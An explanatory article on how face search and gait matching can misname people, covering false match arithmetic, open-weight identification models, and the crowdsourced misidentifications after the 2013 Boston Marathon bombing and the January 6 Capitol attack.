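# Crowdsourced misidentification and the open release of models that can identify people

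## How a person is named from a picture

Misidentification means attaching one person's name to a picture or act of another. It is crowdsourced when volunteers supply the name, often strangers on a social media site who work from pictures posted by the police, a news outlet or members of the public. The best-known early case is the search for the Boston Marathon bombers on the discussion site Reddit in 2013. Since then, face search engines have given individual users at home a powerful way to match faces, and some general AI models that accept pictures can name a person from their face without a search. Some developers publish such models for anyone to download. Whether publication adds to the harm depends on how a name comes to be attached to a picture, and most of that process is simple enough to follow by hand.

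### The steps of a face search

A face search begins with a probe image, the picture of the person someone wants to name. Software finds the face in the picture and adjusts it to a standard size and position. A face encoder, which is a neural network trained on a very large number of face pictures, then turns the face into a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to produce more similar lists for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. No single number in the list represents a simple feature such as the width of the nose.

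The other half of the search is the gallery, the collection of pictures that the software compares with the probe image. The operator runs each gallery picture through the same encoder beforehand and stores the resulting lists with whatever information came with the pictures. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from NIST, the US standards agency that tests face recognition software, notes that this information may include an identity or only some other context. *Face Recognition* (2026), a set of lecture slides by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, gives as examples an entry labelled "Bob on LinkedIn" and another for an unknown person seen in London on a certain day. A face search therefore links one picture to another. The name comes from the label, so a false label produces a false name even when the faces match.

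The software next compares the probe's list with the stored lists and gives each gallery face a similarity score, a number for how alike the two faces are. Developers use different scales. Grother shows two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores indicate a strong match. NIST warns that such scores are not probabilities. A score of 92 out of 100 does not mean a 92 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

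### Thresholds, candidate lists and the missing person

The system's settings determine which faces the user sees next. Some systems apply a threshold, a minimum similarity score for reporting a match, and return nothing if no face reaches it. Others always return a candidate list, a fixed number of the most similar faces ranked from best to worst, however poor the resemblance. In Grother's worked diagram, eight gallery faces score from 3.142 down to 0.016. A system with a fixed list of eight shows all of them, while a system with a threshold of 3.0 shows only the highest-scoring face.

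Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, call the fixed-list use investigation and the threshold use identification. In investigation the threshold is effectively zero, and a human reviewer has to decide whether any face on the list is the right one. People often get this wrong when the faces are unfamiliar. A threshold search also in effect produces a candidate list if the user can keep lowering the threshold until a face appears. Grother's slides include a sequence attributed to Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to the police, in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing and an optional second step lowers it to 42, which returns two leads.

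The difference matters most in an absent-target search, where the person sought is not in the gallery and every candidate is wrong. Software that returns a fixed number of candidates still returns a full list, so Grother puts its false alarm rate in such a search at 100 percent. Avoiding a misidentification then depends on the reviewer rejecting every face. The list looks just like one from a successful search, and its top-ranked face will bear some resemblance to the probe because the software chose it from the whole gallery for its similarity. With a threshold, the software can return no candidates, which is the correct result.

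Engineers count errors in two ways, by single comparison and by whole search:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of one person that the software wrongly rejects.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of absent-target searches that return at least one face at or above the threshold.
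- The miss rate is the share of searches for a person who is in the gallery that fail to return that person.

Raising the threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but increases missed matches. No setting eliminates both, so the operator must choose which kind of error to accept more of.

### What the size of the gallery does

A false match rate that is negligible for one comparison can produce many false matches over millions. If f is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the gallery, the expected number of false matches in an absent-target search is N × f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N avoid a false match is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

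Suppose the false match rate f is one in a million, about the rate Apple quotes for Face ID. Face ID makes one comparison per attempt, between the person holding the phone and its enrolled owner, so a false match is very unlikely at that rate.

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
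| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

The first row is Grother's own example, a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats. If 10,000 people walk in each day, the casino should still expect about five false alarms a day. The last row, where a search returns ten wrong people above the threshold, is closer to what happens when someone searches the open web for a stranger.

In the second to last row, a search of a million faces is expected to return one false match. The chance of no false matches and the chance of exactly one are then equal, at about 37 percent each. Suppose the search returns exactly one match, and the software almost never misses a person who is present. That match is as likely to turn up when the person is absent and a stranger matched as when the person is present and no stranger did. So if there was one chance in ten that the person sought was in the gallery, there is still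 only one chance in ten that the match is right. If f were a hundred times smaller, the same lone match would be right about 92 percent of the time. A user of a face search engine usually knows neither f nor the chance that the person is in the gallery.

The formula treats the comparisons as independent and equally error-prone, but real galleries contain twins, siblings and lookalikes. Some algorithms also adjust their scores as the gallery grows, and Grother notes that this keeps their false positive identification rate roughly constant.

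The false match rate f also varies between groups of people. At a single fixed threshold, one algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The number of false positives therefore depends on who is in the gallery as well as how many people are in it. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from a group whose false match rate is one in 100,000 and 80,000 people from a group whose rate is one in 10 million, with no false matches between the groups. A thousand searches for members of the first group who are not in the gallery give 200 false positives, 25 times the eight given by a thousand such searches for members of the second.

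### What NIST's tests find

The leading algorithms are now extremely accurate under good conditions. Grother said in June 2026 that face search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the gallery picture is not too old, and the probe image is unmanipulated and has only limited quality problems. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, another set of NIST slides, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows how one developer, Rank One Computing, improved. The company's miss rate fell from 31 percent in 2018 to under 0.3 percent in 2023, with 1.6 million people in the gallery and a threshold at which 1 percent of searches for people not in the gallery produced a false positive.

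Those figures imply a false match rate of about one in 160 million, far lower than the one in a million in the table above. The table therefore overstates false matches for a leading encoder and a posed portrait. Its rate applies to a looser threshold, a weaker encoder or a worse picture.

Accuracy has continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it ranked first in NIST's test against 12 million mugshots and that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in NIST's one-to-one test, with the false match rate set at one in a million, the algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 wrongly rejected 1.08 percent of same-person pairs of border photographs.

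Grother also tried the leading algorithms on his own face. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched with earlier and later photographs. Ten algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, from pictures in shadow, with his head tilted by 55 degrees, and in full profile. The algorithms failed on a few pictures. With one, he was outside the first 50 candidates, and with another, only one algorithm found him, at rank 15. The test covers only one man's face, but it shows how much distortion a current encoder tolerates.

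Pictures of suspects often fall outside that tolerance. Blur, low resolution, compression, odd angles and covered faces take a picture outside what Grother calls the capture envelope. Bad pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. For example, a face of 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score when compared with a larger picture of a different person. Both error rates rise as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold that the operator tuned on portraits therefore no longer gives the expected false match rate. If a poor probe image raised the rate from one in 160 million to one in a million, the share of searches returning a false match when the person is not in that gallery of 1.6 million would rise from 1 percent to about 80.

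Aging between the two pictures makes a search more likely to miss a person. An algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 failed to find 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys when the gallery picture was from their early teens and the probe image was taken ten years later.

### Names without a face search

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, can name some people without a gallery. Its training data includes huge numbers of captioned pictures, and when a face repeatedly appears with the same name, training can store the link in the model's parameters. The people it can name this way are mostly those with many pictures on the web. Unless someone adds other tools to the model, the user gets a sentence containing a name, without a similarity score, threshold or other candidates, and a wrong name can read as fluently as a right one. Such a model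 can also read a name badge or recognise a uniform, and this kind of identification is easier to check.

People also infer names from clothing, place and the way a person walks. They might spot the same jacket or bag in another photograph, work out who was on a certain street at a certain hour, or compare two videos of a person walking. The arithmetic is the same as for a face search, with f now the share of people who fit the clue. If one person in a thousand owns a certain jacket, a city of a million has a thousand owners. If a second clue is independent of the first, the shares multiply, so if one person in a thousand carries a certain bag, the expected number of people with both is one. But clues are seldom independent, because people who shop in the same places own similar things, and a volunteer who already has a name in mind tends to notice the clues that fit it.

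### Which parts a release of weights supplies

Naming a person from a picture does harm only when four things are present: an encoder, a gallery, an interface through which someone submits the picture, and a person who acts on the result. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Releasing a face encoder this way supplies the first of the four. That is the hardest part to build, since Grother and colleagues describe encoders as costly trade secrets and the comparison step as usually simple code. The release does not include a gallery. Encoders share no standard format for their lists of numbers, so a downloader cannot use lists made by another company's encoder and needs the pictures themselves, with names.

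Pictures of faces are easy to get. Grother contrasts them with fingerprints and irises and names social media, weddings, conferences and corporate websites as sources. A user with modest skills could collect pictures of the staff of one company or the students of one college. A gallery that small produces few false matches above a strict threshold, but it probably won't contain the person sought. When it doesn't, a user who looks only at the most similar face will always get a wrong name.

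A single download of an open-weight vision-language model includes an encoder, a nearly ready-to-use text interface, and the names stored in its parameters during training, which amount to a small gallery of well-known people. The model can therefore identify few private individuals unless a user connects it to a gallery or to web search.

A hosted face search engine runs its encoder and gallery on the operator's computers, and people use it through a web page. The operator chooses the threshold and can refuse a request, log who searched for whom, remove a person from the gallery and cut off a user who abuses the tool, though it might not do so. With open weights, those controls pass to whoever downloads the model. The developer can train the model to decline requests to name a face, but anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away, and the developer can neither see the searches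 nor recall the copies. Running the model locally also protects some users, because their pictures never reach a company that might keep them.

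## The Boston Marathon search on Reddit, 2013

The Boston search involved no face encoder, open or hosted. At 2:49 p.m. on Monday 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 264. Within hours the FBI asked the public for photographs and video of the scene. *Run Amok* (Tapia, LaLone and Kim, 2014) recounts that thousands of files came in. Many more pictures of the crowd were on the open web for anyone to study.

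Reddit consists of forums, called subreddits, that volunteer moderators run. On the Tuesday after the bombing, the user oops777 set up r/findbostonbombers to collect the posts about suspicious-looking spectators piling up in the site's news forum. It had more than 3,000 users in less than half a day, according to Vice's *Reddit Wants the Boston Bomber's Blood*, an interview with one of the moderators during the hunt. The moderator had no forensic training and compared the forum to a police hotline, with users studying the pictures and sending what they found to the FBI. One of Reddit's five site-wide rules, which Hern (2013) lists in *Reddit matures, and apologises*, forbade posting personal information. Read strictly, the rule let users discuss a stranger's face in public but not say who the stranger was.

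### Sorting the crowd by its bags

At this stage nobody outside the investigation had a picture of a bomber. The public knew of the remains of one or two pressure cookers and a dark nylon bag, so users looked for the bag. Good Morning America reported that they compared its straps, buckles and tags with those on bags in the crowd. One user put a pot the size of a pressure cooker into a backpack to show that it fitted. Users gave spectators nicknames based on their clothes, such as Blue-robed Man and Green Hat Guy, and one user built a theory around 13 nonwhite men.

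Some people in the forum pushed back. The moderator who spoke to Vice said the 13-man theory showed suspicion of Arab people and thought the men were probably just enjoying the day. Users ruled out another spectator because his huge backpack did not hang as if it held anything heavy. But many spectators had dark, bulky bags, and the forum had no second clue to narrow the field. Hern (2013), in *When crowdsourcing goes wrong*, argued that users had no way to confirm that someone who looked like the right person was the right person.

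Reddit users' two favourite suspects were Salaheddin Barhoum, 16, who wore a blue tracksuit and carried a duffel bag, and Yassine Zaimi, 24, who wore a white cap and carried a black backpack. Both had come to watch the race. Morris pointed out in *Leader of chaotic Reddit bomber manhunt lashes out at media* that the backpack resembled the bomber's only in being black and bulky. Other users soon defended the two. One wrote that Barhoum was a track star at their high school and could not have done it. Another said that he worked at a running store, which explained his good shoes, and that on Facebook he was panicking about seeing himself on television. This defence depended on his Facebook details having already leaked.

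Both went voluntarily to local police stations. Officers interviewed them, told them they were not suspects and let them go, according to ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline*. Hours later, on Thursday 18 April, the New York Post printed their photograph on its front page with the headline "Bag Men" and a line saying federal agents were seeking them.

The Post had an email from a law enforcement source which, as quoted by Poynter (2013), said that officials were circulating the photographs "in an attempt to identify the individuals highlighted therein." This request did not accuse anyone. The Post's article acknowledged that it was unclear whether these were the two men investigators had seen on surveillance video, but the front page carried no such caution. The police may have got the picture from the amateurs, since r/findbostonbombers encouraged its users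 to send findings to the FBI. If so, the newspaper mistook the crowd's suspicion for an independent one.

HuffPost's *Boston Bombing Subreddit Gets Stern Warning From Moderators* reported that, the same day, oops777 wrote that the two appeared to be innocent and threatened to permanently ban anyone who posted their personal information. Users kept posting pictures of other spectators.

### How Sunil Tripathi's name spread

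At 5:10 that afternoon the FBI released photographs and video of two men in baseball caps. According to the Daily Dot, officials told the Washington Post that they did so partly to limit the damage to people whom the media and internet users were wrongly targeting. Neither man had featured in Reddit's hunt, so the forum's shortlist was like the candidate list from an absent-target search, in which every face belongs to the wrong person.

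The subreddit's moderators then allowed only pictures of the FBI's two suspects. Users now had a probe image to match to a name, and within a few hours some settled on Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, who had been missing since 16 March. *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that he had taken his own life on the day he disappeared. That was a month before the bombing, so the accusation played no part in his death. His family did not know he had died and were still searching for him.

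Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, trace the rumour to a few Twitter users who thought Tripathi looked like Suspect 2, the man in the white cap. At 7:39 p.m. a former high school classmate tweeted about the resemblance. The tweet sounded credible because the classmate had known him, but it was based on the same grainy pictures everyone else had. Soon afterwards a Reddit user linked to a news report of his disappearance and asked whether Tripathi was the second bomber.

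Stopping would have been easiest at this point. Hern accepts that showing a suspect's face to as many people as possible is sensible, because wanted posters have done it for over a century. He thinks the mistake was publishing the answers. If the users had sent the name to the FBI, investigators could have checked and dropped it without anyone else hearing it.

Reddit users did not need face search software to compare Tripathi with the suspect. They had the FBI's image of the suspect and the pictures from the family's appeal for their missing son. The Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013) described how users made their case with drawings and circles and, for Tripathi, an animation tool. Some users also took his disappearance as evidence, supposing that he had vanished to prepare the attack. Because he was missing, he could not go to a police station to clear himself, as Barhoum and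 Zaimi had done.

Some users objected. Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* quotes one who wrote, "Leave the missing guy alone." The moderators of r/findbostonbombers deleted threads that accused Tripathi, but the Daily Dot judged them too slow. The main thread that named him was in a different part of Reddit, where they couldn't delete anything. Hateful messages filled the Facebook page that Tripathi's family had set up to find him, and the family took it down shortly after 10 p.m. Some users saw its disappearance as a sign of guilt.

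After a police officer was killed, police chased the two real suspects overnight into Watertown, near Boston. Reddit users listened to the police radio through online scanner feeds and typed out what they heard. Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist who relied on their transcripts, posted a short guide to reporting ethics for them. His list of things that were unethical to share included the names of suspects, victims and people who were just in the area.

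At some point an officer on the radio read out the surname Mulugeta, in a matter unrelated to the bombing, and spelled it "M as in Mike." At 2:43 a.m. a Twitter user wrote that the Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. Seven minutes later another user repeated both names and gave the police scanner as the source. One of the names had been on the radio, which probably made both more believable.

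The Atlantic's Alexis Madrigal searched the scanner recordings, Twitter's archives and Reddit for the origin of the claim. According to Luther's *#BostonBombing*, Madrigal found no recording in which the police say Tripathi's name, although many people told him they had heard it. The recordings might be incomplete, or the first tweeter might have been mistaken. Confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes, could explain why other listeners thought they heard the name. They had been reading it on Reddit all evening and were listening to a confusing radio channel for a suspect's name.

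A CBS cameraman and a BuzzFeed reporter quickly retweeted the supposed scanner report, when they could have first asked for the recording or called the police. Accounts of the hacker collective Anonymous spread it further. The Latin Times (2013) wrote that Tripathi was "reportedly" the suspect whom the police had caught. By about 3 a.m. Boston time, his name was at the top of Twitter's trending topics in the United States, according to the live blog of The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper. Reddit users took the report as proof that they had been right, so the crowd and the police appeared to agree, although the police had said nothing about him.

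The rumour collapsed at about 6:40 a.m., when NBC and then the FBI named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The claim that Tripathi's name had come up on the police scanner lasted longer. Hern repeated it as fact in an article of 19 April that sharply criticised Reddit, and a year later Tapia and colleagues still wrote that someone had overheard a name on the scanner.

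### What the Twitter and Reddit records show

Starbird and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets from the week of the bombing that contained "boston," "bomb," "explosion," "marathon" or "blast." They chose three false rumours, searched for tweets about each and sorted them by hand into misinformation, corrections and other tweets.

| Rumour | False tweets | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
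| A girl of eight died running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US government agents or contractors planted the bombs | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The Tripathi rumour drew the most corrections, but most of them came late. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., Twitter users linked him to the bombing one to three times a minute, mostly as speculation. Then, between 2:40 and 3 a.m., the false tweets jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 in the next ten, because people could now say the police had named him. Those last ten minutes produced about a fifth of all the false tweets in the sample, and several times as many as the six hours of speculation. Corrections began to overtake the rumour shortly before the official announcement, which ended it within a few hours.

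The counts are too low because Twitter capped the collection at 50 tweets a second in busy periods, and the collection sometimes failed altogether. The search also missed tweets that contained none of its search words. The 2:43 tweet, as Starbird and colleagues print it, contains none of them, so their sample probably missed many of its retweets too.

Tapia and colleagues tried to measure public opinion of Reddit. From about 23.6 million tweets, they took the 39,435 that mentioned the site and scored them with a dictionary of 1,034 words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. The scores were high at first, while Reddit users were sending pizza and water to survivors and helping people find their relatives, but turned sharply negative from 19 April. The method scores the words in a tweet, whether or not the feeling they express is about Reddit. There was also a gunfight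 and a manhunt that night, and only 1,270 of the tweets they examined mentioned Reddit together with Tripathi. The drop may therefore reflect the other news as much as the false accusation.

Nhan and colleagues analysed Reddit users' posts in *Digilantism*. Some users drew on real expertise, but as a group they neither solved the case nor gave the police significant help. They did find a useful picture, which appeared to show Suspect 2 more clearly than the FBI's own. In a later case, a shooting at Brown University in 2025, a Reddit user's tip did help the police. *Sedition Hunters* (Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) cites *Digilantism* for a count of four misidentifications, which Tripathi, Mulugeta, Barhoum and Zaimi would account for. That count is much too small if it is meant to cover everyone whose picture users circled, since the 13-man theory alone would exceed it. Hern wrote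 of scores of innocent people.

### What happened to the people accused

Tripathi's sister Sangeeta found 58 missed calls on her phone from between 3 and 4 a.m. Reporters from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters were among those who called the family, and television crews went to their home in Boston. A Talking Points Memo reporter left her a voicemail stating as fact that her brother had been identified on the police scanner as a potential suspect. Their mother kept wanting to answer the phone in case Sunil was calling. "Those night hours were horrible," his sister said in an interview quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Media old and new takes heat for Boston coverage* (2013).

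The accusation also interrupted the search for him. In KPBS (2013), his sister explained that the family hoped he might log on to the Facebook page in a public library, see the notes and call home. Afterwards they put the page back up, rang every journalist who had called them and told them they were still looking. Thousands of people posted photographs of messages to him written on their hands. The search ended on 23 April, when his body was found.

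Barhoum and Zaimi sued the Post for defamation in June 2013, saying that the story damaged their reputations and caused emotional distress. The Post replied that it had never named them or called them suspects, and that it had relied on a genuine email from law enforcement. Zaimi's lawyer said that no name was necessary when the men's faces were on the front page under that headline. The parties settled in autumn 2014 on undisclosed terms, according to WBUR's *Settlement Reached In Marathon Defamation Lawsuit* (2014), and agreed to end the suit without appeal. The case therefore ended before a court decided whether printing the men's faces without their names was defamatory. Each side paid its own lawyers, according to *New York Post Reaches Settlement in Boston Marathon Libel Case* (2014).

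Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised publicly within days for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation," having already apologised to the Tripathi family in private. When a user asked the creator of r/findbostonbombers whether it had been worth it, the creator answered "Not even slightly," according to BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*. By then the forum's moderators had closed it to the public, which Reddit's staff had advised them to consider. Asked about new rules, Martin said only that the company was thinking about it. After a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard later that year, Reddit's staff shut a similar group about an hour after it appeared. Martin told Good Morning America that the group was a joke and that the company was enforcing its existing rule on personal information.

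### Reddit or the press

Oops777 blamed the media, saying that the forum's pictures were going only to the FBI until journalists took an interest. That cannot be right, because anyone could read the forum. Martin argued more convincingly that closing r/findbostonbombers earlier would not have helped Tripathi, because the thread that named him was elsewhere on the site. Neal Broffman, who directed a documentary about Tripathi, held reporters responsible. He told CJR that journalists are supposed to be a firewall between the noise and something trustworthy, and that nobody should have called the family based on hearsay. Morris saw little point in separating Reddit from the press, since both broadcast to millions.

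The press did more harm to Barhoum and Zaimi than Reddit did. Reddit users had singled them out, but when the New York Post put them on its front page, the police had already cleared them and the forum's moderators were deleting posts about them.

The causes of harm are harder to separate in Tripathi's case. The surge at 2:50 a.m. came from a false claim about the police that journalists helped to spread, and without it his name might have stayed a rumour among a few hundred people. But the abuse that drove his family to take down their page came more than four hours earlier, when the only grounds for suspecting him were a resemblance, a classmate's tweet and a Reddit thread.

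## January 6: volunteer identifications and a false gait match

On 6 January 2021, more than 2,000 supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from formalising Joe Biden's election victory. Hundreds of them streamed the attack live or posted about it online. The volunteers who tried to identify the attackers had far more video than the users of r/findbostonbombers had eight years earlier, and a clearer rule against posting names. The moderators of r/findbostonbombers had wanted users to send their findings to the FBI, but Reddit users named an innocent man in public.

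The FBI published pictures of people it wanted to identify and asked the public for help. Volunteers organized on Twitter around the hashtag #SeditionHunters, and their main account gained more than 66,000 followers. They had a large advantage over the Reddit users, who at first had no picture of a bomber. The Capitol footage often showed the crime itself, such as a man hitting a police officer, so the volunteers only had to work out who he was.

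### From a face in the crowd to a tip

The volunteers began by collecting and sorting video. Yu and colleagues, who studied the community, describe one website that pinned more than 8,000 videos to an interactive map in time order. Volunteers also shared spreadsheets, some listing the important frames of a single video and others many suspects, with their legal status and notes on their appearance.

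Each unknown person then got a hashtag. If the FBI had published the person's picture, volunteers could use the FBI's number, such as 244-AFO, where AFO stands for assault on a federal officer. They also made up nicknames based on appearance, such as #lordlonghair. The hashtags let strangers pool pictures of the same man without knowing who he was. Many suspects ended up with two, one from the FBI and one from the volunteers, which made the records harder to follow.

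Volunteers built composites from the pooled pictures and posted them with the question "Do you know?" A composite puts several views of one person side by side. It can make up for a poor probe image, because someone who wore a mask while fighting the police may have been unmasked on the lawn an hour earlier. Clothes are a better guide here than in Boston. People usually wear the same jacket all day, so a jacket can link two videos from the same afternoon, though it can't identify the wearer. Another of the community's websites let users filter suspects by headgear, face-covering colour and brand of top.

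One volunteer also built a face-comparison tool on the website capitolmap.com. A user submitted a portrait and got back similar faces. The volunteer chose not to link the faces to names, out of concern about misidentification. The tool could help a user find the same unknown person in other pictures, but it could not rule anybody out, because a portrait of a neighbour who had stayed at home might still return a similar face.

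To identify someone, volunteers needed pictures from outside the riot. Some turned to PimEyes, a search engine that anyone can use to look for a face on the web. A match might lead to a company page or a local news story with a name in the caption. The last step was to send the name to the FBI and keep it off social media. The post that introduced #lordlonghair ended, "Please DO NOT post names on social media."

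Volunteers can make errors before anyone proposes a name. If a volunteer puts two similar-looking men into one composite, anyone who correctly names one of them will also accuse him of what the other did. Volunteers also inferred what people did from where they were. Rioters fought the police for three hours in a tunnel on the west side of the Capitol. Yu and colleagues explain that because the police blocked the whole tunnel, volunteers could use a picture of someone entering or leaving it to accuse that person of fighting officers inside. Such a picture is a reasonable lead, but some people at the entrance may have only watched.

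### A year of tweets

Yu and colleagues collected the 321,662 English-language tweets that 65,282 users posted with the hashtag between 12 January 2021 and 12 January 2022. Only 25,324 contained anything new, and the rest were retweets. They also gathered nearly 1.2 million replies. They used a program to group the tweets by topic and read at least 100 tweets from each topic they reported. The largest topic consisted of requests to share a suspect's picture and contact the FBI.

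They then mapped who retweeted whom. About 63 percent of the accounts had a retweet link to just one other account, and only 1.6 percent, or about 1,000 accounts, had links to more than ten. More than 30,000 accounts, almost half of the network, retweeted @SeditionHunters, which retweeted nobody. The other heavily retweeted accounts included several that volunteers had created for the effort and two belonging to journalists. Most of the community therefore passed pictures on, while a small group filtered the information that came back and made the composites.

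This structure probably encouraged restraint, since a few accounts that refuse to publish names can set an example for everyone else. But Yu and colleagues point out that anyone who fed false information to those accounts, or took one over, would reach the whole community at once.

The evidence that volunteers kept names private is limited. Yu and colleagues found many posts asking people not to name suspects, but no system for monitoring or preventing naming, and they warned that mistakes with terrible consequences could easily happen again. They did not count how often users named somebody anyway. This was most likely to happen in the replies, which they found to be less regulated than the tweets. Their data also leave out private messages and tips to the FBI, so they could not see how volunteers who kept names private chose them, which is the most error-prone part of the work.

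### Arrests count only the hits

Yu and colleagues credit the volunteers with contributing to numerous arrests and legal proceedings, and cite court filings from two prosecutions. The government had arrested more than 840 people by June 2022 and eventually charged more than 1,500. In January 2025, after returning to office, Trump pardoned them, commuted their sentences or ordered their cases dismissed.

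These totals do not show how accurate the volunteers were, because they count only tips that led to arrests, and nobody has published the number of tips that named the wrong person. If the volunteers sent the FBI 100 correct names, the arrest figures would be the same whether they also sent ten wrong names or a thousand. The FBI presumably discarded most of the wrong names after a few checks, and the people named may never have known.

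The arrests do not show how much face recognition helped either. A review of 146 guilty pleas found that 104 of the cases used tips from the public, but only three had a documented use of face recognition. Three is a minimum, because prosecutors had little reason to describe how a tipster first found a name. The tips also did not all come from online volunteers. Many rioters had boasted to friends, relatives or colleagues, who could recognise them without software.

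One of the worst mistakes came in the first days, while the community was still forming. A video showed a man in a hat with the letters CFD throwing a fire extinguisher at police officers. Twitter users read the letters as Chicago Fire Department and named a retired Chicago firefighter, who had been in Chicago that day. Strangers phoned him and called him a murderer. Within days the FBI arrested Robert Sanford, a retired firefighter from Chester, Pennsylvania, after a tip from someone who knew him, and he later pleaded guilty to assault. The letters were a good clue that the man was a retired firefighter, but many towns begin with C, and the users went straight to the best-known fire department.

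### The pipe bomber's walk

The search for another suspect gives some idea of how many tips lead nowhere. On the evening before the riot, someone left two pipe bombs near the headquarters of the Democratic and Republican parties in Washington. Neither exploded, and police found both the next day. Security cameras had filmed a figure in a grey hoodie and a face mask, carrying a backpack and wearing an uncommon model of Nike shoe. The authorities offered a $500,000 reward. In July 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray told Congress that the bureau had assessed about 500 tips and reviewed 40,000 video files. Prosecutors have since charged one man with placing both bombs. If they are right, almost every tip that named somebody must have named the wrong person.

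The pipe bomb suspect's face was covered, so amateurs studied the route, the shoes and the way the suspect walked. On 8 November 2025 the conservative news site Blaze News published *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber*, by Steve Baker and Joseph Hanneman, which named Shauni Kerkhoff as the match. Kerkhoff, a former Capitol Police officer, had defended the Capitol on 6 January and later testified against some of the rioters. The article, which Blaze News has since retracted, rested mainly on a comparison of her gait with the suspect's.

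The analyst compared Kerkhoff's walk in Capitol Police security video from 6 January with the suspect's walk in video from an alley at about 8:16 p.m. the evening before. The comparison also used footage of Kerkhoff playing soccer in Ohio in 2017. The software measured knee bend, hip extension, speed, step length, cadence (steps per minute) and variance, and gave a match of 94 percent. The analyst put the match closer to 98 percent because he thought he could see things that the program handles poorly. Elsewhere in the article his estimate is 96 to 98 percent.

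Blaze News did not name the analyst or the software. It also did not say whether the program was a commercial product, a free download or the analyst's own work, how it combined its measurements into a percentage, or how often it is wrong. Blaze News said its video of the suspect was clearer than the one the FBI had released and came from another source, which it did not identify. An amateur investigator known as Armitas believed the FBI had altered its version to lower the frame rate. Software has to count frames to work out speed and cadence, so if the analyst had the frame rate wrong, both figures were wrong.

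### What a 94 percent match can mean

The 94 percent is a similarity score, like those in a face search, and not a probability. Nobody can work out the chance that Kerkhoff was innocent without knowing how many other people would score just as high, though many readers will have taken the score to mean that this chance was only 6 percent.

A gait-match percentage could be high even for two strangers, because most healthy adults walk in much the same way. Suppose one person takes 70-centimetre steps at 112 steps a minute and another takes 73-centimetre steps at 116 a minute. A simple program might divide the smaller figure by the larger for step length, cadence and speed, then average the results, which would give a 95 percent match. The software that Blaze News used may have been much better than this, but a percentage alone can't show that.

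Suppose that a million innocent people could have been in that alley, that nothing else distinguishes them from the bomber, and that the software always scores the real bomber at 94 percent or higher. The value of a match then depends on what share of the innocent people also score at least 94 percent.

| Share of innocent people who score 94 or more | Number of them in a million | Chance that a person with that score is the bomber |
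|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 50% |

Even if gait software told strangers apart about as well as Apple says Face ID does (the last row), a match would be no more likely to be right than wrong. Blaze News gave no figure for the first column.

Other evidence can narrow the pool of a million. Blaze News pointed to Kerkhoff's height of 5 feet 7 inches and to a slight limp, which it traced to a leg she broke in a college soccer match in 2015. Many people are about that height. The limp is part of her walk, so adding it to the gait score counts the same evidence twice.

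The score is even weaker evidence because of how Baker chose Kerkhoff. He told the New York Times that he had simply been looking at two people on video who had a similar gait, so the software measured the same similarity that had led him to pick her. Somebody in hours of security footage will probably walk like the suspect. Suppose the footage shows 500 people and one innocent person in 100 would score 94 or more. About five people would reach that score, and the chance that at least one would is over 99 percent.

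A proper test would have been fairly easy to run. The analyst could have run many other officers from the same security video through the program and reported how many scored 94 or more. He could also have compared one officer's walk on two different days to see how high a true match scores. Someone else could have given him the clips without saying which walker was under suspicion. Blaze News reported no scores for anyone else and described no such precaution. Without that precaution, an analyst who raises the software's 94 percent to 98 by eye is open to confirmation bias.

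### Research on identifying people by gait

Gait appeals to investigators because a camera can record it from a distance and a mask does not hide it. Experts have given evidence about gait in British courts since 2000. Castro-Méndez, Tovaruela-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic podiatry in the identification of gait by CCTV*, reviewed the research on how reliable such evidence is. Of the 762 records they found in six databases, only nine studies met their criteria, and all nine were small.

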